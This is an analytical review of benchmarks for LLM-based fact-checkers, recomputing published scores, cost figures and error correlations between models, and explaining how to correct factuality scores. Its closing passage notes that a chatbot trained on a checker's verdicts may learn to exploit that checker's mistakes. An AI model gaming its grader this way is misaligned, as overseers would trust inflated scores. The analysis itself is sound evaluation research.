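*Factcheck-Bench*, *OpenFactCheck* and *FIRE* each compare several fact-checkers on the same labelled claims. The papers share several authors and some of their numbers, so they provide less independent evidence than it seems. In all three, the checkers receive a finished list of claims, so none of the comparisons tests claim extraction.

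### Factcheck-Bench: 0.63 against 0.53

Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-GPT*, the first version of the paper later renamed *Factcheck-Bench*, found that the search-based chatbot Perplexity.ai was best at spotting false claims, with a false-class F1 of 0.53. The renamed version added their own checker, Factcheck-GPT, which ran on GPT-4 and scored 0.63. These are the results with web evidence:

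| Checker | False claims caught | True claims flagged | False-class F1 | Share of false claims implied by the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 26% | 0.46 | 20% |
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | 56% | 20% | 0.47 | 19% |
| Perplexity.ai | 76% | 27% | 0.53 | 19% |
| Factcheck-GPT, GPT-4 | 80% | 29% | 0.63 | 28% |
| Calls every claim false | 100% | 100% | 0.33 | 19% |

The last column is a check that anyone can make on a published table. The ratio of false to true claims follows from three of the printed scores:

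```
false claims / true claims
    = (false-class precision × false-alarm rate)
      / (hit rate × (1 − false-class precision))
```

If all the checkers judged the same claims, every row should give the same share of false claims, apart from rounding. Factcheck-GPT's row gives 28% and the others give 19% or 20%, a gap too large for rounding to explain. None of these matches the 25% in the published counts. The baselines have the mismatch noted earlier. The printed precision for "always true" is 0.81, but 472 of 631 is 0.75. Factcheck-GPT's row may count as false the 30 claims that the annotators left undecided, which would give 28.6%, but this is a guess.

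False-class F1 rises with the share of false claims, so the mismatch affects the comparison. If Factcheck-GPT kept its hit rate and false-alarm rate on a set with 19% false claims, its F1 would be 0.53, the same as Perplexity.ai's. Factcheck-GPT catches slightly more errors than Perplexity.ai but also raises slightly more false alarms, so its ten-point lead comes almost entirely from the larger share of false claims in its test set.

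### OpenFactCheck: a different backbone for each checker

In *OpenFactCheck*, Wang and colleagues added two more test sets, FacTool-QA and the 532 segments of FELM-WK. The table shows false-class F1.

| Checker | Backbone | Evidence | Factcheck-Bench | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | LLaMA 3 8B | Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| FActScore | GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
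| FacTool | LLaMA 3 8B | Web | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| FacTool | GPT-3.5 | Web | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Perplexity.ai | Its own model | Web | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4 Turbo | Web | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Calls every claim false | – | – | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The Factcheck-Bench column repeats the earlier paper's figures, including the baselines, so it doesn't confirm them. The model name it gives for the two LLaMA results is also misleading. Those results are identical to results from 2023, and Meta didn't release LLaMA 3 until April 2024, so an older LLaMA must have produced them.

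Factcheck-GPT comes first on all three sets, but it is the only checker that runs on GPT-4. Wang and colleagues attribute its lead over FacTool mainly to the stronger model.

On FELM-WK, most of the scores are no better than a program would get by labeling every claim false. FacTool with LLaMA does slightly better by coming close to that strategy, rejecting 69% of the true claims.

Perplexity.ai caught 76% of the false claims in Factcheck-Bench but only 38% in FacTool-QA and 31% in FELM-WK. The Factcheck-Bench result dates from 2023 and the other two first appeared in 2024, so the service may have changed in between. Some of Factcheck-Bench's examples also came from ChatGPT errors, and Perplexity.ai may have found published reports of those errors.

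### FIRE: the same backbone for all four checkers

Xie and colleagues removed the main flaw of that comparison. They ran FacTool, Factcheck-GPT, SAFE and FIRE with GPT-4o, and then again with GPT-4o-mini. These are the false-class F1 scores:

| Checker | Backbone | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
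| SAFE | GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| FacTool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| SAFE | GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

On FacTool-QA, Factcheck-GPT leads FacTool by 0.10 in *OpenFactCheck* but by only 0.02 when both run on GPT-4o, and FacTool leads when both run on GPT-4o-mini. This strongly suggests that most of the earlier lead came from GPT-4. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the implementation of Factcheck-GPT also changed.

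With GPT-4o, SAFE averages 0.67 over the three sets and FIRE 0.66, ahead of Factcheck-GPT at 0.60 and FacTool at 0.59. With GPT-4o-mini, all four average between 0.58 and 0.61. On average, then, the design seems to matter with the stronger model but hardly at all with the weaker one.

Xie and colleagues conclude that FIRE with GPT-4o performs slightly better than the others, because it has the best result on 7 of 18 measures and SAFE has the best on 6. This count is a poor basis for a ranking because the measures include precision and recall for each class, and a checker can get the highest recall for false claims just by flagging more claims. FacTool with GPT-4o-mini, for example, has the highest recall for false claims on all three sets but raises many false alarms. On FacTool-QA, SAFE caught 43 of the 56 false claims and FIRE caught 40, with the same number of false alarms. It is fairer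 to say that FIRE performs about as well as SAFE at a lower price.

As described earlier, the printed baselines for FELM-WK belong to another version of the set (the precision of "always true" is given as 0.72 instead of 0.54). The checkers' own results don't have this problem, since by the same formula they imply that 46% of the items were false, the same share as in the 184 answers. The corrected "always false" baseline is 0.63. The four checkers score between 0.61 and 0.65 with GPT-4o, and all score below the baseline with GPT-4o-mini.

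Swapping the backbone model inside a checker can change its score more than switching to a different checker. When Xie and colleagues tested FIRE with nine backbones on Factcheck-Bench, false-class F1 ranged from 0.50 with Mistral 7B to 0.69 with o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of that difference is between small open models and commercial ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67, and its model fees were 1/766 of o1-preview's.

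### FacTool on its own test set

Chern and colleagues, who developed FacTool, published its scores on FacTool-QA in July 2023, and later papers report its results on the same 233 claims. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Source of the result | Backbone | False claims caught (of 56) | True claims flagged (of 177) | False-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FACTOOL*, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 43 | 47 | 0.59 |
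| *FACTOOL*, 2023 | GPT-4 | 45 | 26 | 0.71 |
| *OpenFactCheck*, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 47 | 73 | 0.53 |
| *FIRE*, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 46 | 57 | 0.58 |
| *FIRE*, 2024 | GPT-4o | 37 | 34 | 0.58 |

Both GPT-3.5 rows should describe the same system, but FacTool raised 26 more false alarms in the later run. The change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is even stranger. With GPT-4o, FacTool made 53 mistakes instead of 37. It caught fewer errors and also flagged more true claims, so it wasn't simply stricter or more lenient.

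Several things changed between the runs:

- **Model version.** This is certain for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Chern and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, which often returned badly formatted output, so they had to repeat those requests. They announced that the released code would call newer versions.
- **Code.** Wang and colleagues fitted FacTool into their own framework, which may have changed details such as how it handles a failed request. Nobody has measured the effect.
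- **Prompts.** Any change here is a guess. Even identical prompts might suit GPT-4o less well than the models for which Chern and colleagues wrote them.
- **Search results.** Google's results will have changed between 2023 and late 2024. Whether the newer pages made the claims easier or harder to judge is unknown. Some facts may also have changed since people labelled the claims, in which case a correct verdict would count as a mistake.

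The test claims were the same, so they can't explain the difference. Random variation between runs could explain part of it, but probably not the whole net loss of 16 verdicts out of 233. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated identical requests, the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

To find the cause, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time, for example by running the 2023 code with GPT-4o on saved search results. Until someone does, a new checker that scores 0.65 on FacTool-QA will look better or worse than FacTool depending on which paper's FacTool score it is compared with.

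### Later reruns and copied results

Hong, Luo and Wan (2025), in *EMULATE*, reran all four checkers on GPT-4.1 and added one of their own. EMULATE imitates a person searching the web. It ranks the search results by relevance and credibility, opens the best pages, keeps those that help, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient. It makes up to four searches and considers two pages from each. The false-class F1 scores were:

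| Checker, all with GPT-4.1 | FacTool-QA | BingCheck | Factcheck-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| SAFE | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| FIRE | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| EMULATE | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

SAFE, which had the best score on FacTool-QA in the FIRE comparison, is third among the four older checkers here and last on BingCheck, where its F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.46. Part of the drop comes from the test set, because Hong and colleagues kept 160 true claims instead of 100 and removed the "partially supported" ones. With its old hit and false-alarm rates, SAFE would have scored about 0.60 on that mix. The rest comes from false alarms, which rose from 10% to 28% of true claims. Hong and colleagues also had to modify the code of FacTool, Factcheck-GPT and SAFE, but not FIRE, to accept single claims, and this may have affected the results.

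The FIRE and EMULATE papers together contain nine comparisons in which FacTool and Factcheck-GPT use the same backbone and test set. FacTool has the higher false-class F1 in five and Factcheck-GPT in four. So the clear order in *OpenFactCheck* doesn't hold when both systems use the same backbone.

EMULATE has the highest F1 on all three sets, but it finds fewer errors than FIRE. On Factcheck-Bench, it catches about 114 of the 159 false claims and wrongly flags 52 of the 472 true ones, while FIRE catches about 129 and wrongly flags 90. FIRE is the better choice for an editor who considers a missed error three times as bad as a false alarm. Ranking the search results seems to matter a lot in EMULATE. Without that step, its F1 on FacTool-QA fell from 0.68 to 0.57, below the scores of all four older checkers.

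*PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) tests a checker that adds a date and a description of the people or things involved to each claim. The checker then writes structured search queries, selects credible websites, and sometimes searches in other languages. The paper's main table combines new runs with results copied from *OpenFactCheck* and *FIRE*, which causes several problems.

First, SAFE and FIRE use different backbone models in this table, so their scores aren't directly comparable. SAFE has a macro-F1 of 59 on FacTool-QA with GPT-3.5, and FIRE has 79 with GPT-4o. In the FIRE paper's own results, where both use GPT-4o, SAFE has about 80.

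The test sets also differ. Zhuang's "always true" baseline is right on 69.6% of Factcheck-Bench (472 of 678 claims), so the test includes the 47 claims that have no true or false label. A checker with only two verdicts can't score above 93% there. For FELM-WK, the table gives FIRE an accuracy of 63.9% with GPT-4o and 53.0% with GPT-4o-mini, but Xie and colleagues' results imply about 71% and 64%. The table's figures probably come from combining FIRE's precision and recall with the class counts of the 532 segments instead of the 184 answers FIRE judged, which gives 63% and 52%.

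With GPT-4o, PASS-FC has an average macro-F1 of 77.7 over five test sets and FIRE has 76.5, though FIRE scores higher on three of the five. PASS-FC's lead comes mostly from AVeriTeC, the set of real-world claims, where it scores 77.6 and FIRE scores 70.7. Many of those claims depend on a date, so the result fits Zhuang's argument for adding dates, but it doesn't show that PASS-FC is better on ordinary chatbot answers.

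In every one of these papers, the developers' own checker scores best, at least on the measure they emphasise. This doesn't require dishonesty, because developers tune their own system and usually run the others with default settings. Xie and colleagues chose FIRE's settings on Factcheck-Bench and then tested it on other sets. That was the right procedure for their own paper, but it may have helped FIRE when Hong and colleagues later tested it on Factcheck-Bench. A checker's results in a rival's paper are often more informative, and FIRE does well by that standard, coming second on all three sets in *EMULATE*.

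### Cost and time per claim

The *OpenFactCheck* and *FIRE* papers report total costs for 765 and 559 claims. The table converts them to the same units and combines model and search fees.

| Source | Checker | Backbone | Cost per 1,000 claims | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenFactCheck* | FacTool | GPT-3.5 | $19 | 2 |
| *OpenFactCheck* | Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4 Turbo | $52 | 36 |
| *FIRE* | FacTool | GPT-4o | $51 | 19 |
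| *FIRE* | Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4o | $38 | 27 |
| *FIRE* | SAFE | GPT-4o | $17 | 30 |
| *FIRE* | FIRE | GPT-4o | $7 | 8 |
| *FIRE* | FacTool | GPT-4o-mini | $9 | 15 |
| *FIRE* | Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4o-mini | $2.30 | 26 |
| *FIRE* | SAFE | GPT-4o-mini | $6 | 27 |
| *FIRE* | FIRE | GPT-4o-mini | $0.60 | 8 |

FacTool took about 2 seconds per claim in tests by Wang and colleagues, who attribute its speed to processing many requests at the same time. It took 15 to 19 seconds in tests by Xie and colleagues. They may have run it one claim at a time, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess. Anyone comparing speeds needs to know how many requests each checker sends in parallel, because that alone can change whether FacTool or FIRE is faster.

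Some of the costs also depend on choices unrelated to the systems' design. In *OpenFactCheck*, each search cost 1.5 cents for Factcheck-GPT and 0.1 cents for FacTool because they used different companies to access search results. Search fees made up a third of Factcheck-GPT's total cost. In the FIRE comparison, Factcheck-GPT had no search fees because it collected web pages with its own program.

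Xie and colleagues give a price of about a tenth of a cent per search. At that price, the search costs correspond to five searches per claim for SAFE, about one for FIRE with GPT-4o, one for every three claims for FIRE with GPT-4o-mini, and about six per claim for FacTool. FacTool is designed to make two searches per claim. Repeated requests or a higher price for some searches could explain the difference. In either case, the higher bill makes FacTool look more expensive than its design suggests and increases the savings that Xie and colleagues report for FIRE.

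They report that FIRE cuts model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5. Both figures are for GPT-4o-mini, and both compare FIRE with an average of its rivals. The three rivals' average model bill was $1.07, and FIRE's was $0.14. SAFE, whose accuracy is closest to FIRE's, paid only $0.43. This table shows how much the saving depends on the comparison:

| FIRE's saving | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
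|---|---|---|
| Model cost, against the average of three rivals | 7.6 times | 5.2 times |
| Model cost, against SAFE | 3.1 times | 1.9 times |
| Search cost, against the average of FacTool and SAFE | 16.5 times | 5.5 times |
| Search cost, against SAFE | 15 times | 4.9 times |
| Total cost, against SAFE | 9.9 times | 2.3 times |

FIRE is therefore cheaper than SAFE with either backbone model. With GPT-4o-mini, most of the saving comes from searching less, which works only if the model can classify most claims correctly without searching. FIRE would have to search more for obscure or recent claims, so its cost advantage would shrink.

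### Sixteen models in one pipeline

In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (January 2026), Lin, Chen and colleagues kept the checking procedure fixed and changed only the backbone model. Their benchmark, FactArena, compares 16 models at each step as they split a complicated claim into smaller ones, summarise evidence from Google, and give a verdict with a justification. The 400 original claims come from HOVER and FEVEROUS, two older datasets whose claims require combining several facts.

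Four language models act as judges. They see the outputs of two models for the same step and choose the better one, using written guidelines, and no judge assesses its own output. Lin and colleagues convert about 13,000 such judgements into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten comparisons for each one it loses. The table shows some of the models:

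| Model | Elo, splitting | Elo, evidence | Elo, overall | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1188 | 1352 | 1320 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1096 | 1130 | 1128 | 55.1% |
| o4-mini | 1081 | 1130 | 1108 | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1046 | 1066 | 1084 | 66.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1018 | 1033 | 1042 | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 973 | 949 | 949 | 44.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 920 | 917 | 920 | 60.9% |
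| Claude Sonnet 4 | 940 | 908 | 905 | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 938 | 889 | 891 | 51.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 ranks second overall, although four of the models below it in this table give more correct verdicts. Llama 4 Maverick ranks twelfth of the 16 overall but fifth by accuracy. Lin and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone gives an incomplete picture of how well a model checks facts. That is true, but the Elo ratings may be more seriously incomplete, because they show which output the judges preferred, and judges can prefer a clear, detailed case for the wrong verdict. The last column matters more to a user who wants to know whether a claim is true.

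That column is imprecise, however, because each model judged only 200 to 245 claims. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so the top four models are too close to rank. Claude Sonnet 4's 34.7% is well below the score expected from guessing between true and false. The model may have declined to answer, or given verdicts in a form that counted as wrong.

The tests of individual steps are also narrower than their names suggest. In the "claim extraction" test, the model splits one complicated claim, so the score doesn't measure how much of a chatbot's answer it would miss. For the evidence step, the program runs the same search for every model, using the original claim, and passes on only the title and snippet of the top result. The score therefore measures how well a model summarises that result, not how well it searches.

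Five people repeated 100 of the comparisons, and the judges' joint vote agreed with them 75% of the time. One judge, o4-mini, agreed with them 85% of the time on its own, so a larger panel wasn't clearly better. Without the guidelines, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favour models from their own families. The guidelines reduced this, but DeepSeek-R1's high rank still warrants some caution.

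Lin and colleagues also made the test harder by having o4-mini reverse the meaning of the 85 claims, out of 400, that every model had judged correctly. Average accuracy on these claims fell from 100% to 68%. Some decline was inevitable, because the claims were selected for perfect accuracy and some models had probably been right by luck.

### Research reports and newer backbones

The comparison by Huang and colleagues, from March 2026, includes GPT-5. Each checker must label 621 sentences from AI-written research reports as supported or unsupported. None of the four older checkers exceeded 58.5% accuracy. The published precision and recall imply that about 61% of the sentences were supported, so a program that labeled every sentence supported would be more accurate than any of the four.

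Accuracy is misleading here for the same reason as elsewhere, so this table also shows the two error rates. The figures for unsupported sentences and balanced accuracy are derived and approximate.

| Checker | Backbone | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 51% | 61% | 56% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 41% | 80% | 60% |
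| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 37% | 77% | 57% |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 58% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 99% | 22% | 60% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88% | 76% | 82% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | 80% | 86% |
| Accepts everything | – | 61% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, is 13 points more accurate than SAFE, but their balanced accuracy is the same. GPT-Researcher accepts almost every sentence, while SAFE rejects most of the supported ones. Huang and colleagues explain that the older checkers tend to label a sentence "unsupported" when a search fails, and that general research agents accept evidence that is merely on the same topic. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, uses detailed questions to examine each document it finds, and it is the only one in the table that does well on both supported and unsupported sentences.

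The labels somewhat favored DeepFact-Eval, though. Experts revised them in three rounds after reading AI agents' arguments, and DeepFact-Eval was the agent in two of those rounds. The revisions improved the labels, since the experts' accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. But where DeepFact-Eval persuaded an expert of something wrong, its mistake was recorded as the correct answer. This can't explain its whole lead, because no other checker beat it on the hidden claims, whose answers were fixed in advance.

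Much of DeepFact-Eval's advantage also comes from spending more. At $1.16 per claim, it costs more than 150 times as much as FIRE with GPT-4o did in 2024. Checking ten related claims together reduces the cost to $0.21, but accuracy falls to 76.3%, and the share of unsupported sentences it catches falls from about 76% to 56%.

On the ChatGPT claims in Factcheck-Bench, DeepFact-Eval agrees with the labels 82% of the time. In Hong and colleagues' test, FIRE with GPT-4.1 reached 81% and EMULATE reached 85%. The two papers may have prepared the claims differently, so the exact order means little. Still, DeepFact-Eval leads FIRE by 25 points on research reports but shows no clear lead on these short claims from 2023. Huang and colleagues had people re-examine the cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels, without knowing which verdict was the checker's, and its estimated accuracy rose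 from 82% to 93%. They reviewed only disagreements, so 93% is probably too high, but faulty labels may be hiding real differences between the best checkers on this set.

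## When the checker is itself a language model

A chatbot might name Thomas Bouch as a designer of the Forth Bridge because its training text often mentions him alongside the Forth. The verifier probably learned from much of the same text, so it may make the same association and confirm the claim. This shared error is worse than a random one because running the check again won't remove it.

Searching doesn't fully prevent this. FIRE and several other checkers let the verifier answer from memory, and Xie and colleagues found that incorrect recall caused some of FIRE's mistakes. A verifier that uses the search results can still misread them in the claim's favour, for example by treating a page about Bouch's abandoned plan as proof that he designed the bridge.

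### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Some of this excess is expected because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than weaker ones did, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a company added only about two percentage points to the rate of agreement. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, sharing a company and sharing a base architecture each added about seven points.

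Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied something closer to fact-checking. They had 15 open models judge the same statements and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. This rate depends on how often each model accepts false claims (p₁ and p₂) and on the correlation between their errors (ρ):

```
both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))
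```

FacTool with GPT-4 misses about 20% of false claims. If a second checker also missed 20%, and its misses were independent of FacTool's, only 4% of false claims would get past both. If their misses had a correlation of 0.26, about 8% would get past both, and with a correlation of 0.36, about 10%.

Gorbett and colleagues found those average correlations for models from different families and from the same family, using probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. Choosing a model from another family made little difference to the share of false claims that both models accepted, which was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. With a second kind of probe, the order reversed (8.9% across, 8.4% within). When the models answered in text, their errors were about as correlated as with probes, and both models accepted 13.3% of the false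 claims on average.

The strongest models may have even more errors in common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three count as about 1.4 independent judges under the usual formula for correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5.

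Wrong reference labels can produce such a correlation by themselves. Suppose 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge was independently right 96% of the time. The judges would then seem to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.46, because judges that answered correctly would all be marked wrong wherever the label was wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random hardly changed the correlation among their open models, but those models make so many errors themselves that a few bad labels matter much less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge, and lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause.

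### When a model checks its own text

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o and GLM-4, a Chinese model, write news stories and then check claims from them. Each model checked claims from its own stories and from the other's, which helps show whether poor results come from difficult stories or a weak checker. The table covers the false claims, which the models judged without searching.

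| Writer of the stories | Checker | False claims accepted | False claims left without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 29 of 532 | 297 |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 8 of 532 | 375 |
| GLM | GPT-4o | 8 of 537 | 217 |
| GLM | GLM-4 | 10 of 537 | 274 |

When checking GPT-4o's stories, GPT-4o accepted more than three times as many false claims as GLM-4 did. This was partly because GPT-4o abstained less, but even among the false claims on which each model gave a verdict, GPT-4o accepted 12% and GLM-4 accepted 5%. The two models hardly differed on GLM-4's stories. Yao and colleagues conclude that both models make more mistakes on their own text. This is true of the raw counts over all claims, but the effect for GLM-4 is too small to mean much.

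The experiment probably understates the problem. Yao and colleagues asked for stories with false premises, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, so many of the errors came from the prompt. An ordinary chatbot error is more likely to come from the model's memory, and the same model would then use that memory to check the error.

With search, GPT-4o judged more of its own claims, but its verdicts were less reliable. Across all 697 claims, its abstentions fell from 45% to 16% and its correct verdicts rose from 50% to 71%. But the number of false claims it accepted rose from 29 to 68, and the share of its verdicts that were wrong rose from 9% to 16%. Irrelevant search results accounted for 55 of its 92 mistakes. The search found nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them.

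Bakke and Heggelund (2025), however, found in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* that a biased search doesn't always change the verdict. They had Llama 3.1 write imaginary fact-checking documents that supported a claim, refuted it or stayed neutral, and used these to guide the search. About half of the retrieved evidence was unique to each slant, but the final verdicts stayed stable.

Researchers also study self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output too highly. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only eight of 20 models favoured their own output, while nine were biased against it and three showed almost no bias. On a scale where zero means no bias, LongCat-Flash-Chat scored +0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.23. Self-preference also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026)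 found little or no sign that four models resisted corrections to their own drafts when a program could prove the corrections right.

In fact-checking, false beliefs that the checker shares with the chatbot are probably a bigger danger than a bias toward familiar prose, because claim extraction reduces an answer to short, plain sentences and removes most of its style. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, fits this view. Its verifiers accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and on average the difference was larger when the answers were wrong. A general bias toward their own answers wouldn't produce that pattern.

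### How the prompt changes verdicts

Seo and colleagues tested the same models with instructions alone (zero-shot) and with nine worked examples in the prompt (few-shot). The examples raised macro-F1 for all but one of the 12 general-purpose models:

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 |
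| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |

The gains from adding examples to the prompt are large enough to change a ranking. Without examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led o1 by 86.0 to 85.4, but with examples o1 had the best score of all. A new checker that beats a zero-shot GPT-4o may therefore have done so only because GPT-4o's prompt was poor. The choice of examples seems to matter less. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine examples.

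The examples also made most models stricter with ambiguous statements. Based on the published percentages, GPT-4o accepted about 135 of the 159 ambiguous statements (85%) without examples and 98 (62%) with them. Neither figure is wrong, since these statements have no agreed answer. But a chatbot that writes vaguely would get a much lower factuality score from the prompt with examples, even with the same verifier and statements.

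Asking a checker to write out its reasoning can change how often it searches. When FIRE lets GPT-4o-mini do this, the model settles most BingCheck claims from memory. Without written reasoning, its search spending over the three test sets in the FIRE comparison rose from $0.20 to $0.59, or from about one search per three claims to one per claim. GPT-4o's search spending rose only from $0.60 to $0.68. The extra searches didn't clearly help GPT-4o-mini. Its false-class F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.62 on BingCheck, rose from 0.53 to 0.57 on FELM-WK and hardly changed on FacTool-QA.

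Prompts can also have the opposite of the intended effect. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be less strict and more open-minded, the share of true claims it passed in Factcheck-Bench fell from 84% to 81%, and the share of false claims it caught rose from 74% to 77%. The model had become slightly stricter, unless the change was noise.

### Repeat runs and new model versions

Repeating a check doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Yao and colleagues asked each model for five answers per claim, with more randomness, and took the majority verdict. This produced more wrong verdicts than a single answer with less randomness in all four combinations of writer and checker. When GLM-4 checked its own stories, wrong verdicts rose from 15 to 29.

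A new version of the model can change how often a checker abstains even if it makes about as many mistakes. On 47 whole stories by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo declined to judge ten and got eight wrong, while GPT-4o declined two and got nine wrong. GPT-4o looks clearly better if the scoring rule counts abstentions as failures, but the two score about the same if it leaves abstentions out.

A newer version can also be worse at a particular task, which may be why FacTool made more mistakes with GPT-4o than with GPT-4.

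### Correcting a factuality score

All these errors affect the factual precision that a checker reports for a chatbot. On its own test set, FacTool with GPT-4 would report a precision of 69.5%, although 76.0% of the claims were true. The reported figure is too low because FacTool rejected more true claims than it accepted false ones.

If researchers know the checker's error rates, they can undo the distortion. Let a be the actual share of true claims, t the share of true claims that pass (one minus the false-alarm rate), and m the share of false claims that pass (one minus the hit rate). Then:

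```
score = a × t + (1 − a) × m
a     = (score − m) / (t − m)
```

For FacTool, t is 0.853 and m is 0.196, so a = (0.695 − 0.196) / (0.853 − 0.196) = 0.76. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It gives the right answer here because t and m were measured on the same claims that are being scored. Applying these rates to another chatbot causes problems.

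Suppose two chatbots, A and B, are each right on 90% of their claims. The checker passes 20% of the false claims from each, but it passes 85% of A's true claims and 95% of B's, perhaps because A writes about more obscure subjects.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are true | 90% | 90% |
| Score from the checker | 78.5% | 87.5% |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own rates | 90% | 90% |
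| Corrected with the average rates | 83.6% | 96.4% |

The checker alone creates a nine-point lead for B. Correcting both scores with the average rates widens that lead to almost 13 points. Correcting a chatbot's score helps only if the rates were measured on that chatbot's answers.

The example also shows that a good chatbot's score depends mainly on how many of its true claims pass. When 90% of claims are true, a ten-point difference in the pass rate for true claims moves the score by nine points, while the same difference for false claims moves it by one. If a checker passed 40% of the false claims from chatbots in its own family and 20% of those from others, a 90% accurate chatbot from its family would gain only two points, and a 60% accurate one would gain eight. Shared errors can therefore have little effect on a good chatbot's score, even though an editor using the checker would miss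 twice as many of that chatbot's mistakes as those of an equally accurate one from another family.

Kim, Garg and colleagues saw a related pattern when they used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared wrong answers as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. The researchers recommend calibrating every pair of model and judge on true labels.

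Published error rates can be used to test whether one correction fits all models. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared the automatic judge for their image questions with human annotators. The judge correctly identified 82.3% of the answers without a contradiction and 78.3% of those with one. It rated 64.7% of GPT-5's answers and 22.0% of Grok 4 Fast's as free of contradictions. If the same error rates applied to every model, the corrected figures would be 71% and about 0.5%. Since it is hard to believe that nearly every Grok 4 Fast answer contained a contradiction, the judge's error rates probably differ between models, or between the validation answers and those on the leaderboard.

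The correction is also imprecise because FacTool's error rates were estimated from so few claims. Even if those rates applied to another chatbot and its raw score were known exactly, its corrected score would have a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points.

### Training and grading with the same checker

Developers also use fact-checkers to improve chatbots. A checker can remove false claims from the training text, or its verdicts can serve as the reward during training. If the same checker then grades the trained model, the model may score higher for having learned the checker's mistakes.

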